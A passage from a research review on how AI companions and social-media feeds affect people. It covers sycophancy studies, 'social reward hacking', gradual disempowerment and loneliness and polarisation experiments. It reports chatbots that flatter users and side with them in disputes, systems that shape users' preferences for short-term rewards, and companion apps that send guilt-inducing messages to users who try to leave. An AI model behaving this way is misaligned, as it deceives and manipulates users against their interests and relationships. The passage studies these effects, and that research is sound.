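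Satisfaction seems to have dropped because users felt almost as well understood by the affirming chatbot as by the people in their lives. Users of the neutral chatbot felt better understood by people than by AI by 0.56 points, but with the affirming chatbot the gap was only 0.13 points. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The 41% figure is weaker evidence than the rest because the researchers did not assign people to feel more or less understood.

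This is the best evidence so far that comparison lowers people's satisfaction with each other. But the time they spent together hardly changed, differing by only 0.03 SD. Less satisfying friendships may lead to less contact after months or years, but that is a conjecture, and testing it would take longer trials and panel studies of human contact. The experiment also compares two kinds of chatbot, so it shows a harmful effect of flattery, which a developer could reduce. It does not show that talking to chatbots in general makes people seem like hard work.

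### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots side with their users. They gave 11 leading models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions or plans 49% more often than people did. Two thousand of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, and in each case the forum had voted that they were. The models took the user's side in 51% of these cases.

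In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. After eight rounds, those who got endorsement rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point, or 10%, less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise make amends. In two more experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves on the wrong side of a dispute and read a single reply, and the effects were larger. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who got disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got endorsement.

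Participants trusted the flattering chatbot 6 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again, and many called it "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was an AI thought less of the reply, but it affected their judgement of the dispute just as much. So someone can think a chatbot is a poor substitute for a friend and still believe it when it says the friend was to blame.

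One likely reason for these effects is that the flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. However, the experiments compared flattery with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared an affirming chatbot with a neutral one and found that the affirming one did not make people blame the other person more or consider their perspective less. This is a strong objection, although someone can understand the other person's view and still refuse to apologise.

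It is also unclear what a friend would have said. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the human answers to general advice questions came from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists. Friends who hear one side of a quarrel probably take that side more often than strangers do. If so, the gap between the chatbot's advice and the advice it replaces is smaller than 49%.

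The experiments show that flattery affects people's intentions immediately after a conversation. We don't yet know whether months of flattery would weaken the habit of apologising. Three weeks with the affirming chatbot did not change people's intellectual humility, their readiness to admit that they might be wrong, which is an early sign that it might not.

### When the relationship changes what the user wants

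All these mechanisms complicate the usual idea of alignment, which is getting AI systems to do what people want. Developers normally specify or demonstrate a goal, then check whether the system meets it. This assumes that people's goals are stable and form independently of the system. Kirk and colleagues argue that this assumption fails in a long relationship, because the companion influences both what the user wants and how the user judges its replies.

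For example, a woman might begin talking to a companion because she wants the confidence to make friends. After six months of nightly conversations, she no longer wants friends and gives the companion the highest rating. The companion has succeeded if it is judged by what she wants now, but not if it is judged by what she wanted when she started.

Kirk and colleagues therefore call for "socioaffective alignment", which means fitting an AI system to a person's goals while taking account of how the two influence each other over time. This extends Stuart Russell's argument about feeds to systems that people can grow fond of. Kirk and colleagues expect these systems to have a stronger influence, because people take advice more readily from someone they feel close to. The chatbot need not feel anything for this to happen, as long as the user sees a relationship in which each side affects the other,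 past conversations shape later ones, and no other partner could replace the chatbot. Memory, personalisation and giving the chatbot more tasks to do for the user all encourage these three impressions.

Kirk and colleagues also describe a failure they call "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn it short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the user's well-being. This behaviour can benefit a company, and they quote the head of Replika asking how anyone could fail to love something that is "always there for you, that never criticises you".

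A solution would have to settle conflicts within one person. Kirk and colleagues name three: between comfort now and growth later, between accepting influence and making one's own choices, and between AI companionship and human bonds. A companion that always deferred to the user's current mood would settle all three by default.

The argument is mostly conceptual, and Kirk and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had done surprisingly little to test it. The three-week experiment has since provided some evidence. Users felt better understood by the affirming chatbot as the weeks went by. The researchers wiped the chatbot's memory after every conversation, so the change must have been in the users.

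Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University now study how attachment to AI builds up with repeated use. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, reports that many people who start with a general assistant are using it for emotional support within a few days. Because private chats are hard to obtain, the team works from court documents and conversations between chatbots and simulated users. Both are poor substitutes for the studies of real users that Kirk and colleagues want, because court cases cover only relationships that went badly wrong and simulated users become attached only in the ways their designers allow.

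One objection is that friends and spouses also change what people want, and few would call that a failure. Kirk and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell legitimate change from undue influence. Their argument also doesn't imply that companions must draw people away from each other. The woman's companion could have stuck to her original aim and repeatedly urged her to join a choir.

### Machines that make and pass on culture

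Culture changes through variation, transmission and selection. Someone invents a recipe, other people learn it, and some recipes spread while others die out. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) argues that intelligent machines are transforming all three. Machines can come up with new ideas, chatbots pass ideas on, and recommender systems affect whom people learn from and which ideas they see. On this view, people lose influence well beyond companion apps, because a chatbot can take over part of what parents, teachers and elders have done.

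Some of this has already happened. *Machine culture* (2024), a conference talk on the same idea, cites the board game Go, where AI programs have inspired players to develop new ways of playing. Chatbots also seem to affect how people speak. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes an analysis of 740,000 hours of YouTube talks and other recordings from before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, speakers used more of the words and phrases that chatbots overuse, even on religious podcasts. Some of them may have been reading scripts that a chatbot wrote. Saying "delve" more often is harmless in itself, but the change suggests that people copy chatbots much as they copy each other.

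Experiments show that people copy only some of what machines discover. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution* describes an experiment in which people imitated a better solution that an AI had found, but later learners did not adopt it. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) reports a more lasting effect. Its experiment used 30 populations, each with five generations of eight members. In half of the populations, three members of the first generation were machines. The machines' strategy persisted after they were gone when people would rarely have found it themselves but could easily learn it and teach it to others. If people cannot learn a strategy, they could come to rely on machines instead.

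### Culture without human carriers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the most ambitious version of the argument. It treats beliefs, practices, values and works of art as variants that compete to spread. Until now, they have needed people to carry them. Variants that helped people, such as farming techniques or ways to settle disputes, often spread because the communities that held them did well. Harmful variants could spread too, but those that did enough damage tended to disappear along with the communities that held them. The Shakers, an American Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today.

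Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could end culture's dependence on people. Printing presses and cameras changed how culture spread, but people still had to write the books and want to read them. AI could eventually replace human thought at every stage, with machines writing, recommending, summarising and responding to each other's work. An ideology that harmed its followers could then persist even with no followers left. Culture might also shift towards ideas that are easy for machines to process and pass on, and machines could try out new variants faster than people could learn to resist the harmful ones.

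AI companions give people a reason to go along with the change. Kulveit and colleagues note that most people cannot get limitless affection and patience from others, whereas AI can readily supply both. As more social and cultural life passes through AI, people also lose more by staying out. They might not notice a loss if they go along, since they could enjoy more art and better conversation than ever while having less say in how their culture develops. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways flourishing but have little influence on the states around them.

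Their best example of culture that machines help to sustain is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, so descriptions of Sydney ended up in the text that companies used to train later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The feedback loop is real, but people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating. People also still decide whether it survives, since companies now usually adjust their public models to suppress it.

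Machines already produce culture that people learn from, but it is conjecture that they will come to select culture for their own convenience or keep harmful ideas alive without human followers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose control of the institutions around it. If those institutions decayed badly enough, the investment and supply chains behind AI might fail too, which would stop the process but still be a bad outcome.

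Farrell and colleagues see less of a break with the past. *Technohybridism* (2026) reports that they regard large models as cultural technologies comparable to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. The old check was also never very strong. Foot-binding lasted for centuries in China and ended largely through deliberate campaigning, which people can still do.

The most direct reply is that people choose which AI systems stay in use. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that human preferences therefore shape how machines behave. A chatbot that nobody wants to use will not pass on much culture. But this check depends on what people choose. In the last of their main experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots and pick the one they would most like to keep talking to. The affirming one was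 picked by 54.6%. These people were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, but more likely to say that it understood them best.

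## The case that the effects are small or helpful

Some researchers think that neither feeds nor chatbots change people much, because people choose what they watch, read and talk to. They take what suits them from the media, resist most of the rest and discuss it with people they trust. Other researchers think that AI companions do affect people, mostly for the better. Both positions are reasons for less alarm, but they are in tension, because a chatbot that relieves loneliness as well as a person does has more than a weak influence.

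### The limited-effects tradition

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues at Columbia University studied voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential campaign and found that mass media had much weaker effects than early writers on propaganda had supposed. Those writers often assumed that a message went straight into the audience, like an injection. *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication* (Klapper, 1957), a review of this and later work, reports that voters in Erie County were about ten times as likely to keep or strengthen their opinions as to switch sides. A study of the 1948 election in Elmira, New York, found a ratio of nine to one.

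Klapper attributed this to several filters between a message and its audience. People mostly seek out material they already agree with, interpret what they see in line with their views and remember the parts that fit. They also belong to groups whose members think alike, and they risk their standing if they change their minds. In one experiment, people tended to reject messages that contradicted their group's norms, especially if they valued their membership.

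Many people also get their news second-hand. *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* states the hypothesis that ideas often pass from radio and print to "opinion leaders", and from them to less active people. Because opinion leaders tend to be especially loyal to their group's values, Klapper guessed that they usually reinforce what the group already thinks.

He applied the same reasoning to tastes. In a study of about 700 people who regularly listened to classical music on the radio, 53% owed their interest in it at least partly to radio. But nearly all of that group also had another reason to listen, such as a friend or fiancé who urged them to or the hope of raising their social standing, so radio was only part of what changed their tastes.

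Klapper warned against "blindly minimizing" the media's effects. He noted that the media were good at forming opinions on new issues, where neither people nor their friends had a settled view. The filters could also push towards change. For example, enemy propaganda had little effect on soldiers while their unit held together, but they became receptive once it broke up. He also suggested that media might directly change the tastes of extremely isolated people, though nobody seemed to have tested this.

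In *Mass Communication Research* (1963), Klapper summed up the field's conclusion that mass communication is "rarely, if ever, the prime mover". By then he was head of social research at the American broadcaster CBS, which had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but he had reached much the same one before he worked there.

The sociologist Todd Gitlin later objected, in *Media Sociology*, that Lazarsfeld's school looked for short-term, measurable effects on individuals and concluded from these that the media matter little to public opinion. An election study cannot show what decades of television do to a society's idea of normal life. Reinforcement can also be a large effect. If a partisan newspaper keeps a voter from changing sides, that voter looks in the data like someone the newspaper did not influence.

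### The charge of moral panic

Klapper complained that teachers, preachers, parents and legislators had asked researchers "a thousand times over" whether violence in the media produces delinquency. Ambrose (2026) sees the same pattern today. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written in August for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose argues that every wave of new technology triggers a "legislative reflex" to protect children. US states had by then introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills, and Ambrose thinks many of them copy policies that already work badly for social media, such as age checks for every user. Ambrose also advises lawmakers not to spread an "addiction" narrative or make a scapegoat of sycophancy.

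Most children who grew up with violent films and television did not become violent. If most past predictions that a new medium would ruin the young were wrong, similar predictions about recommender systems and AI companions deserve some suspicion. Twin studies also give some reason to doubt large effects, since they suggest that even a shared upbringing has little effect on adult personality.

But past false alarms don't prove that this one is false. "Moral panic" describes how people react to a danger, and people can overreact to a real one. Ambrose also argues against regulating social media and chatbots in the same way because they are "vastly different". If they are that different, the record of older media is a poor guide to what chatbots do.

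Ambrose writes that recent child suicides, shootings and cases of radicalisation show a clear need for effective rules. Ambrose's recommendations include parental controls, a device setting that tells apps the user is a child, measures for conversations about suicide, and more research. Ambrose therefore disagrees with the alarmed side more about how to prevent harm than about whether chatbots can cause it.

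### Why a conversation differs from a broadcast

People choose how to use AI companions, as they do with other media. Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 users of AI companions using the "uses and gratifications" approach, which starts from what people want from a medium. Some wanted to calm down at 2 a.m. without waking a friend. One recently divorced person dealt with more than a hundred people a day at work but missed deeper conversation. Participants' use rose, levelled off or fell as their needs changed, and did not always lead towards dependence. However, all 20 came from Reddit forums for people interested in AI companions, where satisfied users are probably overrepresented.

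Eom and Renner also explain why an AI companion differs from a figure on television. A viewer can form a parasocial relationship with a presenter, a one-sided bond with someone who does not know them. But the presenter says the same thing to everyone, while a companion replies to each user individually and builds up a history with them.

This weakens the inference from broadcasts to chatbots. In the two-step model, broadcasts have little direct effect partly because conversation influences people so much. Unlike a radio speech, a neighbour can answer an objection, notice a doubt and bring the subject up again next week. A chatbot can do at least the first two. For someone who trusts it, a chatbot could replace the opinion leader, in a private conversation where no group is present to disagree. People also consult chatbots about new problems, such as an unfamiliar diagnosis, and Klapper thought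 that media were most influential when people had no settled view.

A chatbot that flatters its users will mostly reinforce what they already think, as the limited-effects tradition would predict. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who described a quarrel to a flattering chatbot became surer that they had been right. This reinforcement still matters a good deal to the other person in the quarrel. Researchers have to measure the influence of chatbots directly, because the weakness of radio campaigns in the 1940s is little evidence of how much chatbots affect people.

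### The loneliness experiments

The best-known evidence that AI companions help comes from Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School. He writes in To Vima's *Can AI make us less lonely?* that the best of these apps work well, but that nobody yet knows whether they will isolate people from real relationships.

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, first looked at app reviews. Loneliness came up in 19.5% of Replika reviews but only 0.4% of ChatGPT reviews, and reviewers who mentioned it gave higher ratings. This suggests that people use companions to feel less lonely, but lonely people may simply rate apps more generously.

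The researchers therefore ran an experiment in April 2023. They randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie, with another participant, on YouTube or doing nothing. A further group talked to Jessie but was told it was a person, and the researchers excluded anyone who didn't believe this. Everyone rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after.

| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
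|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −0.25 SD |
| Chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −0.30 SD |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −0.24 SD |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −0.11 SD (not significant) |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +0.15 SD |

Talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, and more than people had expected. But the person was a stranger doing the same paid task online, which is a much weaker comparison than a friend. The groups were also small. The YouTube group had only 37 people, so its three-point drop in loneliness may well be real even though it was not statistically significant. The researchers excluded about half of the original 601 participants for failing a comprehension check, but the results held with them included.

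In a larger experiment on what makes a chatbot comforting, De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all built on GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 points with a formal assistant. It did not fall with a chatbot that would only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. People also felt much more heard by the companion, which scored 71 out of 100 for this, while the assistant scored 25. In a statistical analysis, feeling heard explained more of the companion's advantage than how competent it seemed.

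In another experiment, with 713 people, the researchers asked about loneliness only afterwards, because asking beforehand might have led people to report an improvement. Those who had talked to the companion scored 25.6 on loneliness, against 36.9 for users of the restricted chatbot. The difference is 0.40 SD, enough to make a person of average loneliness less lonely than about 65% of the others. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the version of the work published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, also reports that distraction and the chance to talk about oneself do not fully explain the effect.

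### Relief today and loneliness next year

In the longest of these experiments, one group spent 15 minutes a day for a week talking to a companion with a memory, while a control group only reported how lonely they felt. Among the 314 chatbot users who completed the week, average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it, a drop of 0.20 SD. After their sessions, they were also less lonely than the 362 people who completed the week in the control group, although the difference was statistically significant on only four of the seven days.

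Loneliness declined over the week at about the same rate in both groups, so the chatbot probably did not cause the decline. The 2024 working paper concluded that a companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week", while the published version describes "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) states that the benefits do not accumulate from one session to the next. Someone could therefore get six points of relief every evening and still be as lonely at the end of the year.

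De Freitas and colleagues describe loneliness as a state that urges people to seek company. Relief from a chat with an AI companion could therefore prolong loneliness by weakening that urge, but it might equally calm a person enough to phone a friend. A questionnaire given right after the chat would produce the same result in both cases.

The long-term effect also depends on what the chatbot replaces. Klapper recounts a study of two comparable Canadian towns, only one of which had television. Children in the town with television read fewer comic books and pulp magazines and saw fewer films, but their more serious reading hardly differed. A new medium seems to replace whatever met the same need before, and a companion that makes people feel heard meets some of the needs that friends do.

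Longer studies disagree about whether companions reduce loneliness. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 students in which a chatbot did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a study in which Replika users were less lonely than a control group even after five months.

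### What an average can hide

Some users report benefits far larger than these averages. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. Thirty of them (3%) said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Among the other 976, 23% said that it had stimulated their relationships with people, 8% said that it had displaced those relationships, and 69% reported neither.

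The survey by Maples and colleagues had no comparison group, so it cannot show what would have happened without Replika. It also missed most people who had tried the app and given up on it, and it could not include anyone who had died. When the data were collected in late 2021, Replika used some scripts written by clinical psychologists and referred users who mentioned suicide to crisis lines. Some of the benefit may have come from these features, which other companions may lack. The students were also less isolated than their loneliness suggests, since about 90% were lonely but 90% also felt that they had medium or high support from others.

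A real benefit to a small share of users would barely change the average. If a companion improved the well-being of 3% of its users by one standard deviation, a trial would need more than 17,000 people in each group to detect the effect reliably. If it also harmed another 3% by the same amount, the average would not change.

Klapper made a similar point about violence on screen. He thought researchers generally agreed that it did not turn normal children into delinquents, but might make already maladjusted children behave worse. The number of people affected can be large even if the proportion is tiny. De Freitas puts Character.AI's active users at 28 million, so if one in a thousand were seriously harmed, that would be 28,000 people.

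Any small average effect could hide groups of people whom a companion helps or harms. That possibility is a reason to look for such groups, but it is not evidence that they exist. Researchers can test for them properly by naming in advance the people they expect a companion to help or harm, such as those with few friends or a history of depression, and recruiting enough of them to measure the effect.

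### A base from which to approach other people

Some supporters hope that companions will also make people more confident with each other. De Freitas bases this idea on attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. In this theory, a reliable attachment figure provides a "safe haven", where a person goes for comfort, and a "secure base", which gives them the confidence to explore. A toddler who trusts her father to stay on the bench goes further into the playground. Similarly, a shy student might find it easier to ask a classmate to lunch after rehearsing with a chatbot, knowing she can talk to it again if he says no.

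This would change the result in the earlier example of the tired man. He valued an evening with his friend at 8 points, but the effort of going out took away 5, leaving 3, so he stayed at home with a companion worth 4. If talking to the companion also made going out less daunting, so that the effort took away only 3.5 points, the evening with his friend would be worth 4.5 and he would go. The same app can therefore draw people away from their friends or towards them, depending on whether it does more to make staying in pleasant or going out easy.

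The loneliness experiments support only the idea of a safe haven. To support the idea of a secure base, De Freitas cites a six-week study in which college students who used a companion designed for well-being felt more connected to their university than students who didn't use it. He also notes that 18% of teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey had used companions to practise social interactions. In another study, people who saw their companion as more humanlike reported that it had a larger effect on how they dealt with others.

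De Freitas calls this the "most tentative" part of his argument, because the studies rarely compare companions with other kinds of support. The teenagers' answers show that they practise, but not that practising helps them with real people, who are less patient than a chatbot and sometimes say no. Students can also feel connected to a university without spending time with anyone there. A better test would randomly assign shy people to a companion or to some other support, such as a weekly phone call, and count how often they met other people over the following months.

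A secure base should also help people leave. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotionally manipulative messages when users tried to leave, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" A companion that sends such messages may still comfort a lonely person, but it makes them feel guilty for leaving.

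## Do ranked feeds change political views?

Experiments on feeds have involved far more people than experiments on AI companions. Some of the largest ran on Facebook and Instagram around the US presidential election of November 2020. Academics from American universities conducted them with staff at Meta, which owns both platforms. The academics had the final say over what they wrote, and Meta could not block the results. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, evaluated the collaboration. He called the studies rigorous but said that "Meta set the agenda" in ways that made the researchers less independent (Iyer, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 2023).

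### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Researchers changed the feeds or adverts of some volunteers, left a control group's unchanged and surveyed both groups about politics. The table shows four of these experiments.

| Change | Length | Effect on the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Three months | On Facebook, uncivil posts fell by 43% and posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 69% |
| No reshared posts | Three months | Political news fell by more than half, and posts from untrustworthy sources by 31% |
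| Fewer posts from politically like-minded sources | Three months | Their share of the feed fell from 54% to 36% |
| No political adverts | Six weeks | Political adverts disappeared |

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one. People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms. They spent 37% more time each day than the average monthly user, compared with 73% more for those who kept the ranked feed, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). But the chronological feed had no significant effect on people's political knowledge, on how far apart their views on issues were, or on affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly people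 feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

Removing reshared posts did not significantly change polarisation either, but it left participants knowing less about the news, because reshares carry a lot of reliable reporting as well as rumours. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that, in a study of more than 60,000 people, removing political adverts from the feeds of randomly chosen users had no detectable effect on polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

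The most precise of these results comes from *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023). The researchers studied 23,377 Facebook users and, for some of them, gave a lower ranking to all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Posts from the other side rose from 21% to 28% of these users' feeds, and posts from sources with no clear leaning rose by more. People also reacted to the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate than before. The researchers measured eight political attitudes and detected no change in any of them. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero.

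One likely reason is that political posts made up only about 7% of the median user's Facebook feed, as Nyhan and colleagues found. Even a large change to the feed may therefore have been a small change to the political information people got, which also came from television and conversation. Nyhan and colleagues also note that, for ethical reasons, they only reduced like-minded content, and that adding more of it might have had a larger effect.

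Another problem is that the control group saw an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm for part of the study. During the experiments, Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on the ranked feed fell by about 24% around that time. This mainly undermines Guess and colleagues' finding that the algorithm reduces people's exposure to untrustworthy content. They may also have missed some harm that the ordinary algorithm does, though the experiment had already been running for almost six weeks by election day.

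The questions may also have been too broad. Tech Policy Press describes an internal Facebook study in which large changes to the algorithm had no measurable effect on well-being or on how meaningful people found the platform. The Facebook researchers recommended asking people about specific experiences instead. People's feelings about a political party probably change more slowly than their opinions of last week's news.

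### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that the type of feed people used affected their views on the news. In 2023, X's users could choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following", so the researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. They randomly assigned American users to one of the feeds, paid them a few dollars to stay on it and surveyed them again after about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people.

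About three-quarters of the participants had already been using the ranked feed. The experiment therefore tested both turning the algorithm on for people who had not been using it and turning it off for people who had. In the table, positive numbers for political attitudes mean a more conservative position, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
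|---|---|---|
| All attitudes to policy and current news | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (n.s.) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD (n.s.) |
| Seeing the investigations into Trump as unacceptable | +0.08 SD | 0.00 SD (n.s.) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD (n.s.) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 SD (n.s.) | 0.00 SD (n.s.) |
| Use of X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (n.s.) |

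An effect of 0.12 SD would make someone in the middle of the scale more conservative than about 55% of the others. Among people who stayed on the chronological feed, 20% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed. Democrats hardly changed their views, so the shift came from Republicans and independents.

To find out why, Gauthier and colleagues had some participants install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each version of their feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were about 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, while those by news organisations were 58% less common. People who switched the algorithm on also became more likely to follow conservative activists (by 0.18 standard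 deviations), but no more likely to follow liberal accounts.

This could explain why turning the algorithm off had no effect. Suppose a man switches to the ranked feed in July, sees a post by an activist he has never heard of and follows her. If he goes back to the chronological feed in September, he will still see her posts, because that feed shows him everyone he follows. Gauthier and colleagues checked what participants' chronological feeds would have contained at the end of the study. The feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched.

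The same mechanism could explain why this result differs from Meta's. Guess and colleagues turned the algorithm *off* for people who had already chosen their pages and groups, many of whom had used Facebook for years. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who leaked thousands of internal documents in 2021, made a similar objection when the Meta studies came out. She argued that thousands of users had already joined enormous groups by the time of the experiment, and that posts from those groups would have flooded a chronological feed (Stars and Stripes, 2023).

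The two sets of results also conflict less than they seem to. Changing the feed did not change affective polarisation on either X or Facebook. On X, it did change opinions about recent events, which fits Klapper's view that the media have the most influence on new issues.

The study had 4,965 participants, but the evidence for the mechanism comes from far fewer. Only 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand, of whom 580 switched and 626 stayed. The true effect could plausibly be from 0.04 to 0.21 SD. If the effect is confined to Republicans and independents, the evidence for it comes from roughly half of those 1,206 people. The data on whom they followed cover only 556 of them.

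The experiment also compared two different groups, rather than turning the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the result, but people who deliberately avoid an algorithm may also react to it differently in ways that a survey does not measure. A direct test would give people the ranked feed for seven weeks, take it away and see whether their views moved back.

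Other platforms may lean in a political direction too. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) describes 567 week-long tests in which automated accounts watched political videos and recorded what TikTok recommended next. Such tests can separate a slant in the recommendations from users' own choices, but they can't show whether the recommendations change people's opinions. Gauthier and colleagues measured opinions as well, but they cannot say why X's algorithm favoured conservative posts. It may only have been predicting what people would respond to, with no incentive to shift their preferences.

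### Removing hostile posts

Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many things, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, it showed people fewer uncivil posts but more untrustworthy ones. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only people's exposure to the kind of post that seemed most likely to set them against each other. *Science* published a version of the work in 2025.

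Researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X, and 1,256 completed the study in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight warning signs, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to any cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as polarising. After three days with an unchanged feed, one group had these posts moved far down their feeds for a week, which cut the group's exposure to them by 91%. Another group had about 11 extra polarising posts a day added to their feeds. Each group had its own control group.

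Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer polarising posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Polarising posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but this effect was gone by the final survey. Neither change to the feed had a significant effect on how much people used X.

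Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. This makes the effects sound large mainly because the yearly rise is small. The effects are also uncertain, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. But the two groups moved in opposite directions by similar amounts, as we would expect if the posts caused the shifts. Politics made up about a third of the participants' feeds, so the same intervention would probably have less effect on Facebook, where feeds contain less politics.

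This experiment is compatible with the null result on affective polarisation from Gauthier and colleagues. Removing hostile posts is a bigger change than reordering them, since a chronological feed can also be full of hostile posts if the accounts someone follows write them.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test of the same idea. They held a competition for new ranking systems, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. They used a browser extension to apply these rankings to Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included another presidential election. The 9,386 participants each saw feeds ordered by one of the five rankings or, in the control group, the platforms' ordinary feeds.

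| Ranking | What it did | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044 SD |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Raised posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and lowered insults and outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Uprank Bridging | Raised the constructive posts only | Lower (n.s.) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Lower (n.s.) |
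| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Lower (n.s.) |

Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. On the 100-degree scale, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, because they felt both warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. An effect of 0.027 SD would move the median person past about 1% of the others. A simple comparison of two groups would need more than 21,000 people in each to detect an effect this small reliably. Stray and colleagues needed fewer because they also measured how each person changed over time.

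The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can reduce polarisation without necessarily losing engagement, which the result for X supports. But users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. The decline was largest with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow.

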